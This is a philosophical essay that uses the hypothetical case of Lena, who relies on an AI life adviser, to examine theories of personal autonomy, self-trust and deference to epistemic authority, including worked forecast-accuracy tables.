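An adviser that teaches Lena how to reflect could affect her in the same two ways that fashion affects the student. Suppose that in the first year she asked how people decide what to do with their lives, and the AI told her to look for something that absorbs her, shows visible progress and will still appeal to her in a year. She has used these three criteria ever since. Boatbuilding scores very well on them and nursing a dying neighbour scores badly, although many people would think nursing at least as good a use of a year. When Lena now asks whether the AI has guided her well, she judges it by the criteria it taught her,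 so it scores well too.

The AI need not have lied or intended any of this. It may have offered the criteria because they predict well what people will stick with. Christman acknowledges the general problem, which other philosophers have raised as an objection to his view. Someone can manipulate a person's reflection as well as her desires, and it is hard to say what adequate reflection would be without already knowing what self-government is.

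The procedural theorist can reply that all teachers do this, since nobody invents her own standards from nothing. Meyers thinks that children pick up the skills of autonomy from parents who use them, often without realising it. Nancy Hirschmann, a political theorist who also writes in Veltman and Piper, draws on John Stuart Mill, who accepted that circumstances form a person's character but held that he can help form it by putting himself in new circumstances. Mill thought the wish to do so comes from suffering the effects of the character one has, or from happening to admire something better. If learning one's standards from others were enough to destroy autonomy, nobody would be autonomous, and the concept would be useless for criticising anything.

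This reply shows that the source of Lena's standards cannot be the whole problem. But it also applies to the student, since magazines and friends are teachers of a kind. Anyone who thinks the student has a problem and an ordinary pupil does not must find a difference in what the two learned.

Meyers distinguishes values that belong to the process of choosing from values that dictate the choice. Her list of skills relies on values such as clear-sightedness and resilience, but a person with a good memory and a lively imagination could still choose boats, the cello or a convent. The norm that a woman's worth depends on her looks, by contrast, dictates many of her choices. If the AI taught Lena to notice when she is bored and to picture other lives in detail, it gave her abilities she can use to question both her interest in boats and the AI. The three criteria fall somewhere in between, since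 they look like a neutral method but favour a certain kind of life.

The comparison with the student is much weaker if Lena has ever used what the AI taught her to reject one of its suggestions, or has come to doubt one of the criteria. If she has done neither, we learn less than we might expect, because someone who gets good advice has few occasions to reject it.

A human teacher's biases may also be easier to recognise than an AI's. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) argues that a human assistant has a position in the world and concerns of his own, whereas an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user's situation. It also discusses a definition on which a good AI assistant avoids actions that would surprise the user. A pupil may realise years later that her cello teacher overrated discipline because he had sacrificed so much for it, and discount what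 he said. Lena's AI has no such biography for her to consult. It expressed its standards in her vocabulary and fitted them to her life, so she may find it hard to tell which of her standards came from the AI.

Schiller and colleagues' argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and it mainly concerns assistants that act for people. Someone could also reply that an adviser with no sacrifices to justify has less reason to sway its pupil. Still, their point is a problem for Christman's test in particular, because Lena has to recognise an influence before she can react against it.

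### Seeing what matters

Whether the standards Lena learned were good ones has made no difference so far, but some philosophers think it is decisive. The best-known example comes from Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo is raised by his father, an evil and sadistic tyrant, to share his outlook. He grows up cruel and has exactly the desires he wants to have, so he could satisfy a theory that requires only endorsement. But Wolf denies that he is free or responsible for what he does, because his childhood left him unable to tell right from wrong. She adds a condition of sanity, which she defines as the ability to know moral as well as factual truths.

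A child of kind and honest parents had no more control over her upbringing than JoJo had over his. Wolf nevertheless treats them differently, because the child became able to see what she has reason to do and JoJo did not. On this view, called a normative competence view, what matters is whether other people's influence left a person with that ability.

Suppose Lena used to judge any pursuit by how much other people admired it, until conversations with her AI adviser led her to notice the satisfaction of fitting a joint well where no one will look. She now responds to a reason she could not see before. On a normative competence view, this makes her more autonomous, even though she would not have changed without the AI.

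Critics object that Wolf's condition applies to moral responsibility, not autonomy. JoJo's upbringing may excuse him from full blame, but his cruelty could still be his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Benson revised his early view, which resembled Wolf's, because he wanted to keep responsibility and autonomy separate.

On Benson's early view, a free agent can identify the standards that apply in some part of life, appreciate them and use them to assess what she might do. The standards come from people and institutions she is connected to through friendship, family, work or neighbourhood. This view is less controversial than Wolf's because it does not depend on objective moral truth, but it makes the student hard to criticise, since she is thoroughly competent with the standards around her. To say that she lacks competence, Benson needs a standpoint outside fashion,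 and it isn't clear where he would get one. He suggested that women create better norms together, for instance in the consciousness-raising groups of the women's movement.

Lena could have the same trouble. In a boatyard she would learn the builders' standards, and she might use them to find fault with her hull or the AI's plans for it. If she talks about boats only with the AI, she may be competent only with the standards it gave her.

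A more recent version, Knutzen's *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (2020), goes further than Benson by putting reasons first. Most philosophers of autonomy start by asking whether a person's attitudes are truly her own. Knutzen treats that question as secondary to her capacity to "track and pursue what genuinely matters", and he explains autonomy as control that responds to genuine reasons and values. On this approach, whether Lena can see what is worthwhile about building boats matters more than whether the idea came from her or from the AI. Knutzen recognises that such a view may seem illiberal, since officials could claim to know what genuinely matters and overrule anyone who disagreed. He argues that a competence view, properly understood, need not conflict with liberal commitments.

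Normative competence theorists make the best case that a superior adviser could increase Lena's autonomy. But her adviser's record does not establish that it has done so, because the record covers only how well it predicts what she will go on valuing. A courtier could have predicted JoJo's tastes perfectly without making him any better at judging what is worth valuing.

The ability also has to be Lena's own. If the AI shows her why one curve in a hull works better than another, she can look for such curves herself. If it tells her that boats are worthwhile and she takes its word for it, she may have a good aim without seeing what is good about it. Knutzen notes that many philosophers connect autonomy with independence of mind, which means holding an attitude because of one's own appreciation of the world and not just because somebody recommends it. We could test for this by switching the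 AI off for a month and asking Lena to judge pursuits she never discussed with it.

### Aims that nobody can hold autonomously

Strong substantive theorists judge the aim itself, no matter how well a person reflects or how much she understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Thomas Hill as holding this view. On this interpretation, the Deferential Wife's choice to be subservient is not autonomous because she makes the moral mistake of not treating herself as her husband's moral equal.

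Susan Babbitt appeals to a person's objective interest in flourishing. As Meyers reads her in Veltman and Piper, someone from a marginalised group who has the talent for medical research cannot autonomously settle for being a pharmacist. Babbitt thinks the Deferential Wife needs a conversion that changes her sense of who she is, since more information would not change her mind.

Meyers objects that the wife does not choose such a conversion autonomously. The methods that free her from servility could also make her the mindless follower of a cult leader. Babbitt agrees that an involuntary transformation can destroy autonomy. Meyers therefore argues that Babbitt must either explain how to tell who can be trusted to convert others or admit that the wife's autonomy depends on luck.

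An AI that someone talks to every day could bring about such a conversion gradually. Suppose Lena at first believed she had no talent for anything, and six years of encouragement changed her mind. Babbitt could count this as a gain in autonomy even if Lena never agreed to the change. But at the beginning, Lena had to rely on her old, diffident judgment to decide whether the AI deserved her trust.

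Stoljar starts from what she calls the feminist intuition, that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. She sometimes objects only to preferences that such norms influence too much. Meyers points out that "too much" could mean that a woman follows oppressive norms in every part of her life, that she follows one that does her terrible harm, or that she follows them only because she wants to fit the stereotype.

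None of this gives Stoljar a reason to doubt that Lena chose boats autonomously, since no norm of femininity led her to them. To extend the intuition to this case, Stoljar would have to find another false and damaging norm that Lena absorbed from the AI, such as the belief that ordinary people are too foolish to plan their own lives.

Benson objects that strong substantive accounts confuse self-rule with right rule. He calls the ability to discern what is true and good "orthonomy" to distinguish it from autonomy. The history of the word "autonomy" supports him. According to Knutzen, it seems to have first meant the political independence of Greek city-states. A city was still autonomous if it made foolish laws for itself, but not if a foreign governor ruled it wisely.

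This complaint is stronger in Lena's case than in the Deferential Wife's, because Lena's adviser really might be a wise governor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strong substantive theorists hold that preferences are autonomous if and only if their contents are morally permissible or correct. Taken literally, this implies that Lena would be fully autonomous if the AI assigned her only worthwhile aims and she never thought about them, which cannot be right. Defenders can say instead that good content is necessary but not sufficient. But then they need something else to explain what is wrong with assigned aims, and that explanation is the part of the theory we would need in Lena's case.

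Procedural theorists add that judging aims by their content leaves too little room for differences between people. Friedman thinks that traditional women's lives often express values worth caring about. Christman thinks that citizens of a democracy should be able to argue about whether unequal relationships are acceptable, and that calling people in such relationships non-autonomous excludes them from the argument in advance. Benson replies that a person's right to take part in politics does not depend on how autonomous her choices are, so a theorist can call her non-autonomous without excluding her. This answers Christman's objection but gives no positive reason to judge autonomy by content.

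Normative competence theorists can partly answer the charge that they confuse self-rule with right rule, because a competent person can still choose badly. Someone who can recognise that a promise binds her may break it anyway. Meyers thinks Stoljar's version is still open to the charge, since it requires true beliefs about which norms are correct and so leaves little room for rejecting them. Stoljar later conceded that her original paper had confused a limit on what people may want with a requirement that they be able to judge what they want.

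### Verdicts on three aims

To see where the theories differ, suppose Lena could have come out of the same six years wanting to build boats, to campaign for a ban on AI advisers, or to do whatever the adviser suggests. In each case she has thought the aim through with the AI's help and endorses it. The AI even gave her the best arguments for the ban. None of these philosophers wrote about such cases, so the verdicts below apply their principles to new ones.

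| Account | Building boats | Campaigning against AI advisers | Doing whatever the adviser suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman: endorsement | Autonomous | Autonomous, and more so if she campaigns for the sake of autonomy | Autonomous if it reflects what she most cares about, but less so |
| Meyers: competency | Autonomous if she used her skills to settle on it | Autonomous if she used her skills to settle on it | She may choose it skilfully, but she then stops using her skills on major questions |
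| Christman: non-alienation | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous as long as she can reflect on its history without alienation |
| Wolf, early Benson and Knutzen: competence with norms or reasons | Autonomous if she can see what is worthwhile about it | Autonomous if she can judge the arguments on both sides | Autonomous only if she could recognise a bad suggestion |
| Hill and Babbitt: content | Autonomous, unless it wastes her talents (Babbitt) | Autonomous, unless it wastes her talents (Babbitt) | Not autonomous if it amounts to subservience |
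| Stoljar: the feminist intuition | No objection | No objection | Not autonomous if oppressive norms led her to it |

Christman and Meyers have no reason to give Lena extra credit for the campaign, even though it looks like the most independent of the three aims because it opposes the adviser that shaped her. If she adopted the AI's case against AI advisers without examining it, the campaign is no more her own than an interest in boats that she adopted the same way. Someone who has thought hard about boats does not have to turn against her adviser to prove that she governs herself.

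Unlike the other procedural theorists, Friedman holds that acting for the sake of autonomy makes a person more autonomous, because that person makes autonomy a lasting concern in their life. Benson objects that this does not follow from Friedman's own criteria. A campaigner for autonomy gives it a larger place among her values, but those values are no more her own than a boatbuilder's are if both have endorsed their values equally. Benson seems right, and without this claim Friedman's account would treat the two as equally autonomous.

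The theories disagree more deeply about the aim of doing whatever the adviser suggests. Hill and Babbitt can object to the aim itself. But Hill's reason, that the Deferential Wife doesn't see herself as an equal, fits Lena less well. Lena could follow the AI because it is usually right about her and still think that her interests matter as much as anyone's. She would then be like a patient who follows a good doctor's orders, although the AI's advice would cover her whole life.

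Meyers and the normative competence theorists can object to such an aim without a rule against it, because they can consider how it affects Lena's abilities. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* contains a related proposal that content-neutral conditions should apply to a person's past, present and future. A procedural theorist could then ask how a choice affects later ones. When the current boat is finished, Lena can decide whether to build another. If she has spent the years until then doing whatever the adviser suggested, she may still be free to stop, but she will have had little practice at deciding whether she should.

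## Can she trust her own judgment when another's is better?

A person with little practice at deciding may also stop believing that she can do it. Lena could go through every step of reflection that Friedman or Christman requires, conclude that she no longer wants to build boats, and keep building them because the AI disagrees and she gives her own conclusions no weight. Several philosophers have therefore made self-trust, roughly reliance on one's own competence and judgment, a condition of autonomy. They disagree about whether this reliance must be justified, which matters for someone whose adviser has better judgment than she does.

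### Reflection that nobody relies on

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Trudy Govier argues that procedural accounts of autonomy take for granted a person's sense of her basic competence and worth. These accounts require her to rely on her own reflection and judgment, which she can do only if she has that sense and can keep it when others criticise her. Otherwise she works out what she wants and then discounts the answer, so her reflection has no effect. Govier draws on the experience of women who survived rape or incest, who tended to blame themselves, think less of themselves and doubt their own competence and judgment afterwards. They could presumably reason as well as before, but they trusted their conclusions less.

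Govier's *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem* (1993) describes self-trust as much like trust in a friend, which involves thinking well of her motives and competence, being willing to depend on her, and accepting that she may let you down. Govier allows that someone can have too much self-trust, and that trusting oneself does not rule out trusting others. On this account, autonomy requires only a core of self-trust. Lena could meet this condition while following the AI on most things, as long as she still thinks her own judgment is basically sound.

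Carolyn McLeod sets a stricter condition. Her 2002 book, *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy*, draws on women's accounts of miscarriage, assisted reproduction and prenatal screening. Perry, in a review of the same title, thinks she uses these accounts skilfully. One of the women, Anna, miscarried at six weeks and was in turmoil afterwards, but felt unable to say what she was feeling. People often tell women in her position that it was a blessing in disguise, or that they could have lost a baby. McLeod thinks Anna felt incompetent to describe her own emotions partly because the people around her did not treat her loss as something to grieve.

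McLeod describes self-trust as optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity. She adds that a person must affirm her own moral worth and that her self-trust must be justified. Someone who overestimates or underestimates her competence in some area lacks the self-trust that autonomy requires there. Anna's distrust of herself was unjustified, since nobody was better placed than she was to know that she was grieving.

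*Self-Trust, Social Roles, and Autonomy* argues that both too much and too little self-trust can undermine autonomy. Alessandra Tanesini distinguishes a healthy form of trust in one's own intellect, which she calls confident optimism, from arrogant, timid and servile forms. She traces each to a corresponding kind of self-esteem. Two people could therefore consult an AI equally often, one because she is confident enough to ask for help and the other because she thinks little of herself.

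### The physician's wife

Paul Benson's best-known case concerns a woman who is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, takes her temperament for a disorder, calls her hysterical and treats her as if she were going mad. She becomes helpless and disoriented, and loses her sense of her own worth.

Benson adapted the case from the 1944 film *Gaslight*, in which a husband convinces his wife that she is losing her mind so he can get her jewels. In Benson's version the husband is a physician who means well, which makes the case harder for a procedural theorist. If the wife looked back at how she came to doubt herself, she would find a loving husband and the best medical science of her time, and so nothing to resist. She passes Christman's original test, and her ability to reason is intact. Benson still denies that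 she is a free agent, because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does.

Allen (2008), in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, defends the procedural side. He asks whether the wife would still accept how she came to doubt herself if she learned that the diagnosis was wrong, and presumably she would not. But this reply could also imply that anyone who acts on false information is unfree, when someone who takes an umbrella because of a mistaken forecast of rain has chosen freely. Allen therefore distinguishes between reasoning from a falsehood, as the person with the umbrella does, and being unable to reason properly because of one. The diagnosis damages the wife's capacity to evaluate her own abilities, character and conduct, and without that capacity she will not deliberate about anything important, such as whom to see.

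Benson replied to Allen, in correspondence, that the wife still has her deliberative skills and has only stopped trusting herself to use them. Allen answers that her skills are less effective if she is unwilling to apply them to important decisions. Both think she has lost freedom by losing confidence, but they disagree about whether a procedural theory can explain this.

Benson later built this idea into an account of what makes an action a person's own. *The Communicative Dimension of Personal Autonomy* (Pisani, 2024) explains that, on this account, a person takes ownership of an action by claiming the authority to speak for it. To claim this authority, she must authorise herself, though she need not do so consciously. People can authorise a partner to act for them just by treating the partner as having that power, and they can authorise themselves in the same way. But a person cannot do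 this unless she regards herself as worthy of the authority, and the physician's wife doesn't.

Benson (2011) argues in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* that a person's view of herself as fit to answer critics comes before any disposition to answer them, since she can hold that view without being fully disposed to answer. He calls his account weakly substantive, but it does not require anyone to hold a liberal or egalitarian view of her own worth.

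Pisani objects that Benson lets people acquire autonomy after the fact. Someone who gave in to a religious leader's pressure could make the act autonomous years later by answering for it. Benson accepts this consequence. It sounds odd for a single past act but less so for a long pursuit. Even if Lena took up boats in the first year only because the AI suggested them, she has gone back to the bench on hundreds of mornings since, and she may have made the later work her own.

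People can also feel competent when they are not. Wilson (2020), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, gives the example of a child who is sure he can decide whether to have his whole arm tattooed. Benson (2005) added that a person's confidence must be reasonable, meaning that it would survive rational consideration of how she came to have it. Wilson replies with the case of a person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in a society that does not recognise it. This person keeps leaving late for appointments, takes full responsibility and thinks badly of their own character. They could review how they came to see themselves as answerable and find nothing wrong, because the fact they need is not available to them. The physician's wife lacks a fact too. Reflecting on how an attitude arose cannot by itself show whether self-trust or self-distrust is accurate.

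### The cost of being accurate

Lena knows that her forecasts are right 70% of the time and the AI's 90%. If her self-trust must fit her competence, as McLeod thinks, it should take account of these figures.

If Lena predicts that she will still want to build boats next spring and the AI predicts that she won't, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that over a hundred such forecasts, including those on which they agree, the AI is wrong ten times and Lena thirty. Lena does best in their disagreements if they never make the same mistake, and even then she is right in only ten of forty. If their mistakes are independent, she is right in about one disagreement in five. If she makes every mistake the AI makes as well as some of her own, she is never right when they disagree.

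If Lena judges her own abilities accurately, she will therefore expect to be wrong whenever she and the AI disagree about what she will value. A woman with the same abilities but no AI could justifiably rely on her own forecasts. Lena seems to have become less autonomous by learning that the AI's forecasts are better than hers. Overrating herself would not solve the problem, because McLeod would count that against her too.

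McLeod could reply that Lena is as competent as she was before, since she is still right seven times in ten. This is true, so she has no reason to think herself a fool. But Govier's point was that people need to rely on their own conclusions, and Lena now has a good reason not to rely on her forecasts whenever a disagreement makes a difference.

Refusing to listen would not make Lena more autonomous either. In *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy* (2023), Hinchman and Westlund argue that autonomy requires appropriate trust in others and that inappropriate mistrust undermines it. They observe that self-obsessed people often frustrate their own aims, but accept that being open to correction makes a person easier to manipulate. That risk gives Lena a reason to check the AI, but it does not make her own forecasts any better.

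### Being entitled to decide

One solution is to separate trust in one's answers from self-authorization, the sense that one is entitled to decide. Lena can agree with the AI that she will probably be tired of boats by spring and still start another one, because she considers the decision hers.

Mackenzie (2008), in *Relational Autonomy, Normative Authority and Perfectionism*, notes that we assume autonomous people have the right and the responsibility to exercise authority over their own lives, even if they don't always do so wisely. She argues that a self-governing person must see herself as the legitimate source of that authority, and can keep seeing herself this way only if others recognise her authority too. An AI adviser's record doesn't threaten her right to decide, because even if its advice were always right, the life in question would still be hers.

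Bagnoli (2023) says in *Normative Isolation* that a person's claims call for attention whether or not they turn out to be valid. If Lena says she wants to stop building boats, the AI should take this seriously even if it predicts she will regret it. It may argue with her, but it shouldn't treat what she said as a mere forecasting error.

Self-authorization does require some competence. The wife in Benson's example lost her authority over her life because she no longer thought she could meet the standards that others might apply to her. And if claiming the right to decide were enough, the confident child with the tattoo would qualify. The better view is that Lena needs enough competence to understand her situation, weigh considerations and give reasons of her own, but doesn't need to be more competent than everyone else. Someone who is right 70% of the time about what she will value can plausibly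 do this, and she does not become less able to do it when a better judge comes along. McLeod's condition is not a problem for Lena if it concerns this kind of competence.

This solution is weak because a person can keep her standing to decide and do very little with it. A monarch who signs every bill parliament sends has the authority to make laws but does not govern. If Lena approves whatever the AI proposes, she may sincerely regard herself as the one who decides and still leave most of the deciding to the AI.

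### What only she can know

Another solution is to say that autonomy requires self-trust only about matters to which a person has special access. Lena can feel whether she is bored at the bench this morning, while the AI has to infer it from what she says and does. Anna's case makes this limit attractive, because she stopped trusting her knowledge of her own grief, which she had the least reason to doubt.

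Straehle, who studies vulnerability, argues that some vulnerable people stop trusting their own introspection and, as a result, cannot endorse or take responsibility for their choices. An AI could have this effect without saying anything false. If it often told Lena that the tone of her messages showed she had not really enjoyed the day, and it was often right, she might stop consulting her own feelings and ask the AI how she felt. Its advice might then get worse, because much of what it knows about her comes from her own reports.

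But Lena's special access to her present feelings does not extend to how she will feel next year. That is a prediction, and the AI is better at predictions. She may also be wrong about why she is bored. Most of the large questions in her life, such as whether to devote the next three years to boats, depend on predictions and causes as much as on present feelings.

Even about the future, she has one advantage over an outside observer, because she can help make her own forecast true. When she decides to stick with boats, she gives herself a reason to be building them next year, and she may come to value them more because she has stuck with them. An observer who only watched could not help make the forecast true, although the AI does more than watch. Even so, some questions about what she will value are partly up to her, so she should not treat them all like predicting the weather.

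### Trusting the AI by trusting herself

Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that a person can rely on someone else without trusting herself less. She begins by observing that nobody can prove her own faculties reliable without using them. If Lena checks her memory against her diary, she has to trust her eyes to read it and her reasoning to compare the two. Everyone who believes anything therefore trusts her own faculties more than she can prove they deserve.

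Zagzebski then argues that this commits a conscientious person, one who does her best to reach the truth, to some trust in others. Such a person will notice that other people have the same basic faculties and that many of them are conscientious too. She therefore has the same general reason to trust their faculties as her own, and it would be inconsistent to give theirs no trust at all. If she conscientiously judges that somebody else is more likely to be right about some matter, then trusting herself gives her a reason to believe that person. Zagzebski goes further and argues that an authority's view should replace the person's own reasons for belief, but one can accept the earlier argument without accepting this.

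If Zagzebski is right, Lena may be trusting herself when she defers to the AI. Zagzebski wrote about people, and an AI may not share human faculties, but Lena can check its forecasts against what happened without assuming that it does. If she did not trust her own memory and her sense of what she values, she would have no reason to think the AI was right 90% of the time.

This solution works only if Lena has made the comparison or has some other good reason to trust the AI. Landes and colleagues found that participants moved towards sensible-looking advice almost regardless of the adviser's record, and deferring in that way expresses little trust in one's own faculties. Even if Lena judged the AI carefully in her first year, she may have followed it from habit ever since, and the AI may have changed.

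Zagzebski's argument also helps explain what goes wrong for the physician's wife. She accepts the diagnosis because she judges that her husband is a good doctor. But if she is as unstable as he thinks, she has reason to doubt that judgment too, so the diagnosis undermines her grounds for believing it. The AI's verdict on Lena doesn't do this, because a person who is right 70% of the time about her future tastes can still keep an accurate record of whose predictions come true.

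### Is Lena in the same position as the wife?

Both women defer to an expert they trust, and neither would object to how she came to do so. The most obvious difference is that the diagnosis is false and the AI's record is accurate. As Daventry defines gaslighting in *Seeing Oneself as a Source of Reasons*, the victim comes to believe falsely that she is not a source of reasons in some domain, which may concern what is true or how others should treat her. This can happen without anyone intending it, as when a woman reports that a colleague slapped her and a well-meaning friend advises her to get used to such things. Lena does not fit the definition if she believes only that the AI predicts better than she does, since that is true and she can still contribute plenty of reasons.

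But accuracy is not enough to protect her. Allen points out that one can torment a person with the truth. Someone who keeps reminding a woman of her real faults, and suggests that she can't fix them, can leave her unable to evaluate herself, just as a liar could. If the AI responded to each of Lena's ideas by telling her that she is wrong three times in ten and always will be, the error rate would be accurate, but the effect on her could still be much like the physician's.

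The two cases also differ in how much respect each woman receives. The physician treats his wife's outbursts as symptoms, so if she angrily disputes the diagnosis, he can take her anger as further evidence for it. Lena's AI gives reasons when she asks, and she can dispute them. But people who feel answerable for their choices are not always respected. Daventry objects to Benson that many victims of gaslighting hold themselves answerable. The wife in the film accepts the blame when her husband plants his watch in her purse and accuses her of stealing it.

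Daventry describes the real case of Jane Mickelson, who as a college student visited a man she hardly knew and found herself at a party for their wedding, which had never taken place, because he had told his family and friends that they were married. She was deeply uncomfortable but played along for the weekend, because she had learned as a child to put other people's comfort first. She judged the situation correctly but did not treat her own discomfort as a reason to object. Lena differs from Mickelson if she follows the AI because it helps her get what she cares about. She would be more like Mickelson if she went along with its plans for her week because her own wishes no longer seemed worth mentioning.

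The third difference is the effect on self-worth. The wife doubts herself as a whole, while Lena has reason to doubt only one kind of judgment. Wilson holds that a choice is less autonomous the more it is motivated by a lack of self-respect, which includes confidence that one can form and pursue worthwhile plans. Lena can defer to the AI because it forecasts well without lacking self-respect, but she does lack it if she defers because she thinks people like her cannot run their own lives, even if the advice is equally good.

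In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett explains the value of self-worth differently. He thinks a person is autonomous to the extent that others would find it hard to subject her to their wills, and a sense of her own worth makes this harder. This suggests a reason, which McLeod could not accept, for Lena to trust herself slightly more than her record warrants.

Together these differences show that Lena does not now share the wife's problem, provided that her doubts go no further than the figures support and the AI treats her wishes as reasons. She may still come to share it later.

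### When self-distrust comes true

Suppose Lena stops making her own forecasts because the AI's are better, and after three more years she is right only 55% of the time. She now has even more reason to defer, because she can be right in at most ten of every fifty-five disagreements with the AI, or 18%, down from a maximum of 25%. So she practises even less. She may have judged her competence correctly at every stage, yet she ends up being right not to trust herself. The physician's wife could regain some confidence by learning that the diagnosis was false, but Lena would have no such mistake to discover.

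Allen describes a similar decline caused by flattery. A supervisor gets an insecure worker to do a menial job by regularly telling her that no one else in the department can do it properly. At first she only loses the desire to examine herself critically. Allen thinks her ability to do so then weakens, as any ability does when it isn't used. Accurate advice might have the same effect on Lena, since a person whose plans keep working out has little reason to examine how she makes them.

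Allen offers no measurements, and Lena's forecasts could even improve. Few people learn how often they are right about their own future tastes. Lena could learn a lot by writing down her forecast before asking for the AI's, then checking both a year later. If she always asks first, she will find out only how accurate the AI is.

Some losses of skill do not matter for autonomy. A sailor who relies on GPS, for example, still chooses where to go. But Lena would lose some of her ability to decide what to pursue and to notice if the AI began to advise her badly. Self-authorization would not protect her indefinitely, because it requires enough competence to understand her situation and give reasons of her own, and she could eventually fall below that level. McLeod thinks people have moral responsibilities to themselves, and one could argue that maintaining this competence is among them.

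Lena could practice without losing much accuracy. If she picked one forecast in ten at random and relied on her own judgment for it, she would be right 88% of the time overall, compared with 90% if she always followed the AI. Nobody knows whether one in ten would be enough to keep her own accuracy at 70%.

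## When should the adviser's word replace her own reasons?

Leaving aside the value of practice, Lena has to decide what to do with her own reasons once she has heard the AI's verdict. Suppose she is bored with dinghies and expects to enjoy building a larger boat, but the AI predicts that she will hate it. She could treat the forecast as a strong reason against the larger boat and weigh it against her boredom. Or she could decide on the forecast alone and give her boredom no weight. Philosophers call the second response pre-emption, because the authority's verdict replaces the person's own reasons.

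### Authority as a service

The idea that someone else's word can replace a person's own reasons comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that following an authority can be the best way for people to act on the reasons that apply to them. He wanted to explain how one person could have authority over another, since people ought to act on those reasons and it seems irrational to do something merely because somebody ordered it. His account, the service conception, has three main theses.

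According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Raz's model is an arbitrator. If two neighbours ask her where their fence should go, she should consider the boundary's history and each neighbour's needs, and ignore her own preferences.

The normal justification thesis, which *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023) quotes in full, explains when such directives are binding. Normally, to show that someone has authority over a person, we must show that the person would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting the directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. These reasons do not include the directives themselves. The test applies to each person and subject separately. Raz's pharmacologist, for example, knows enough about drugs that she need not defer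 to the law on which ones are safe, but she should still defer to it on subjects she knows less about.

Raz's pre-emption thesis is that a binding directive "should replace some of" a person's other reasons and not simply be added to the rest, as he writes in a passage Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. If each neighbour treated the arbitrator's ruling as one more consideration about the fence, they would soon be arguing again. Quigley notes that Raz lets people keep thinking about the replaced reasons, as long as they do not act on them.

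In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz also requires that the matter be one on which acting for the right reasons is better than deciding for oneself without the authority. This independence condition implies that even a perfect judge could lack authority over parts of someone's life, because it can be more important for that person to decide for herself than to decide correctly.

Lena's AI bases its advice on her interests, and its record suggests that she would do better by accepting its forecasts than by relying on her own. But it only advises her. In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams contrasts a boss who orders an employee to attend a meeting with a coworker who asks her to come. The order settles what her job requires, while the request is only one reason to weigh against her other work. Adams adds that it is often rational to defer to people who have no standing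 to demand it. A stranger who tells a smoker to stop may be right about smoking, but the smoker can still question the stranger's right to tell him to. Similarly, Lena may have good reason to defer to the AI on some matters even if it has no right to insist.

### From orders to beliefs

Raz's theory is mainly about what to do, but much of what the AI tells Lena concerns what to believe. Linda Zagzebski, who argues that trusting oneself commits one to trusting others, extends his theses to belief. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her as holding that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". An adviser's belief has this authority for someone if she conscientiously judges that adopting it is more likely to give her a belief that survives her own reflection than working the matter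 out herself.

Zagzebski adds that this reason does not depend on what the authority believes. If Lena accepts on these terms that she will hate the larger boat, she must be just as ready to believe that she will love it if the AI predicts that instead. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an AI would not need a mind to qualify.

In Zagzebski's first examples, a person trusts someone else's way of forming a belief more than her own. McMyler points out in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that nobody in these examples tells anyone anything. Lena cannot observe how the AI makes its forecasts, so its record is her main evidence that its way of making them is better than hers.

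### A hundred forecasts

The record is also the basis of the main argument for pre-emption. According to this argument, if an authority is more reliable than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its view, and any compromise with your own view will make you less accurate.

Suppose Lena and the AI each answer a hundred yes-or-no questions about whether she will still value some pursuit in a year. Lena gets 70 right and the AI gets 90 right. If their errors are independent, meaning that neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is, both are right on 63 questions and both are wrong on 3. They disagree on the remaining 34, of which the AI gets 27 right and Lena gets 7. Her accuracy therefore depends on what she does when they disagree.

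| What Lena does when they disagree | Right when they agree | Right when they disagree | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows herself | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Overrides the AI in a random third of cases | 63 | about 20 | about 83 |
| Always follows the AI | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| Overrides it in six cases where she knows something it does not, and is right in five | 63 | 31 | 94 |

If Lena overrides the AI in a random third of their disagreements, she loses about nine of its correct answers and gains about two of her own. This is the pre-emptionist's best evidence. She will do about as badly if she follows her own view whenever she feels strongly and her strong feelings are no more accurate than her weak ones.

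She can do better than the AI, however, if she can tell when it lacks relevant information. For example, her wrists may have started to hurt after a day of planing, and she hasn't told anyone. If she overrides the AI in six such cases and is right in five, she gets 94 right in total. Overriding the AI helps only if she is right in more than half of the cases she picks. If she overrides it in twelve cases and is still right in only five, her total falls to 88.

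Lena's own opinion is useful even when she follows the AI every time. When she and the AI agree, they are right in 63 of 66 cases, or 95%. When they disagree, the AI is right in 27 of 34, or 79%. If she discarded her own opinion, she would be 90% confident in every forecast, which is too little when they agree and too much when they disagree. She might buy three years' supply of timber if she is 95% sure she will stick with boats, but only enough for the next hull if she is 79% sure.

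The track-record argument therefore works against people who give their own opinions too much weight. But weighing reasons does not require compromising between them. If Lena knows only the two verdicts and the two track records, weighing them correctly will lead her to side with the AI every time, though with less confidence when her own verdict differs.

### Lange's case against pre-emption by AI

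Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities if authority depends on reliability and being better placed to know, rather than on having beliefs. But he denies that users should let their outputs pre-empt, or replace, users' own reasons. Philosophers have raised three objections to pre-emption by human experts, and Lange thinks each is stronger when the expert is an AI.

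One objection is that experts make mistakes and may overlook something a layperson knows. Lange expects people to miss such oversights more often with an AI, because its excellent record can make them assume it has already considered everything they know. If Lena assumes the AI has taken her sore wrists into account, for example, she will not mention them or use them to question its forecast.

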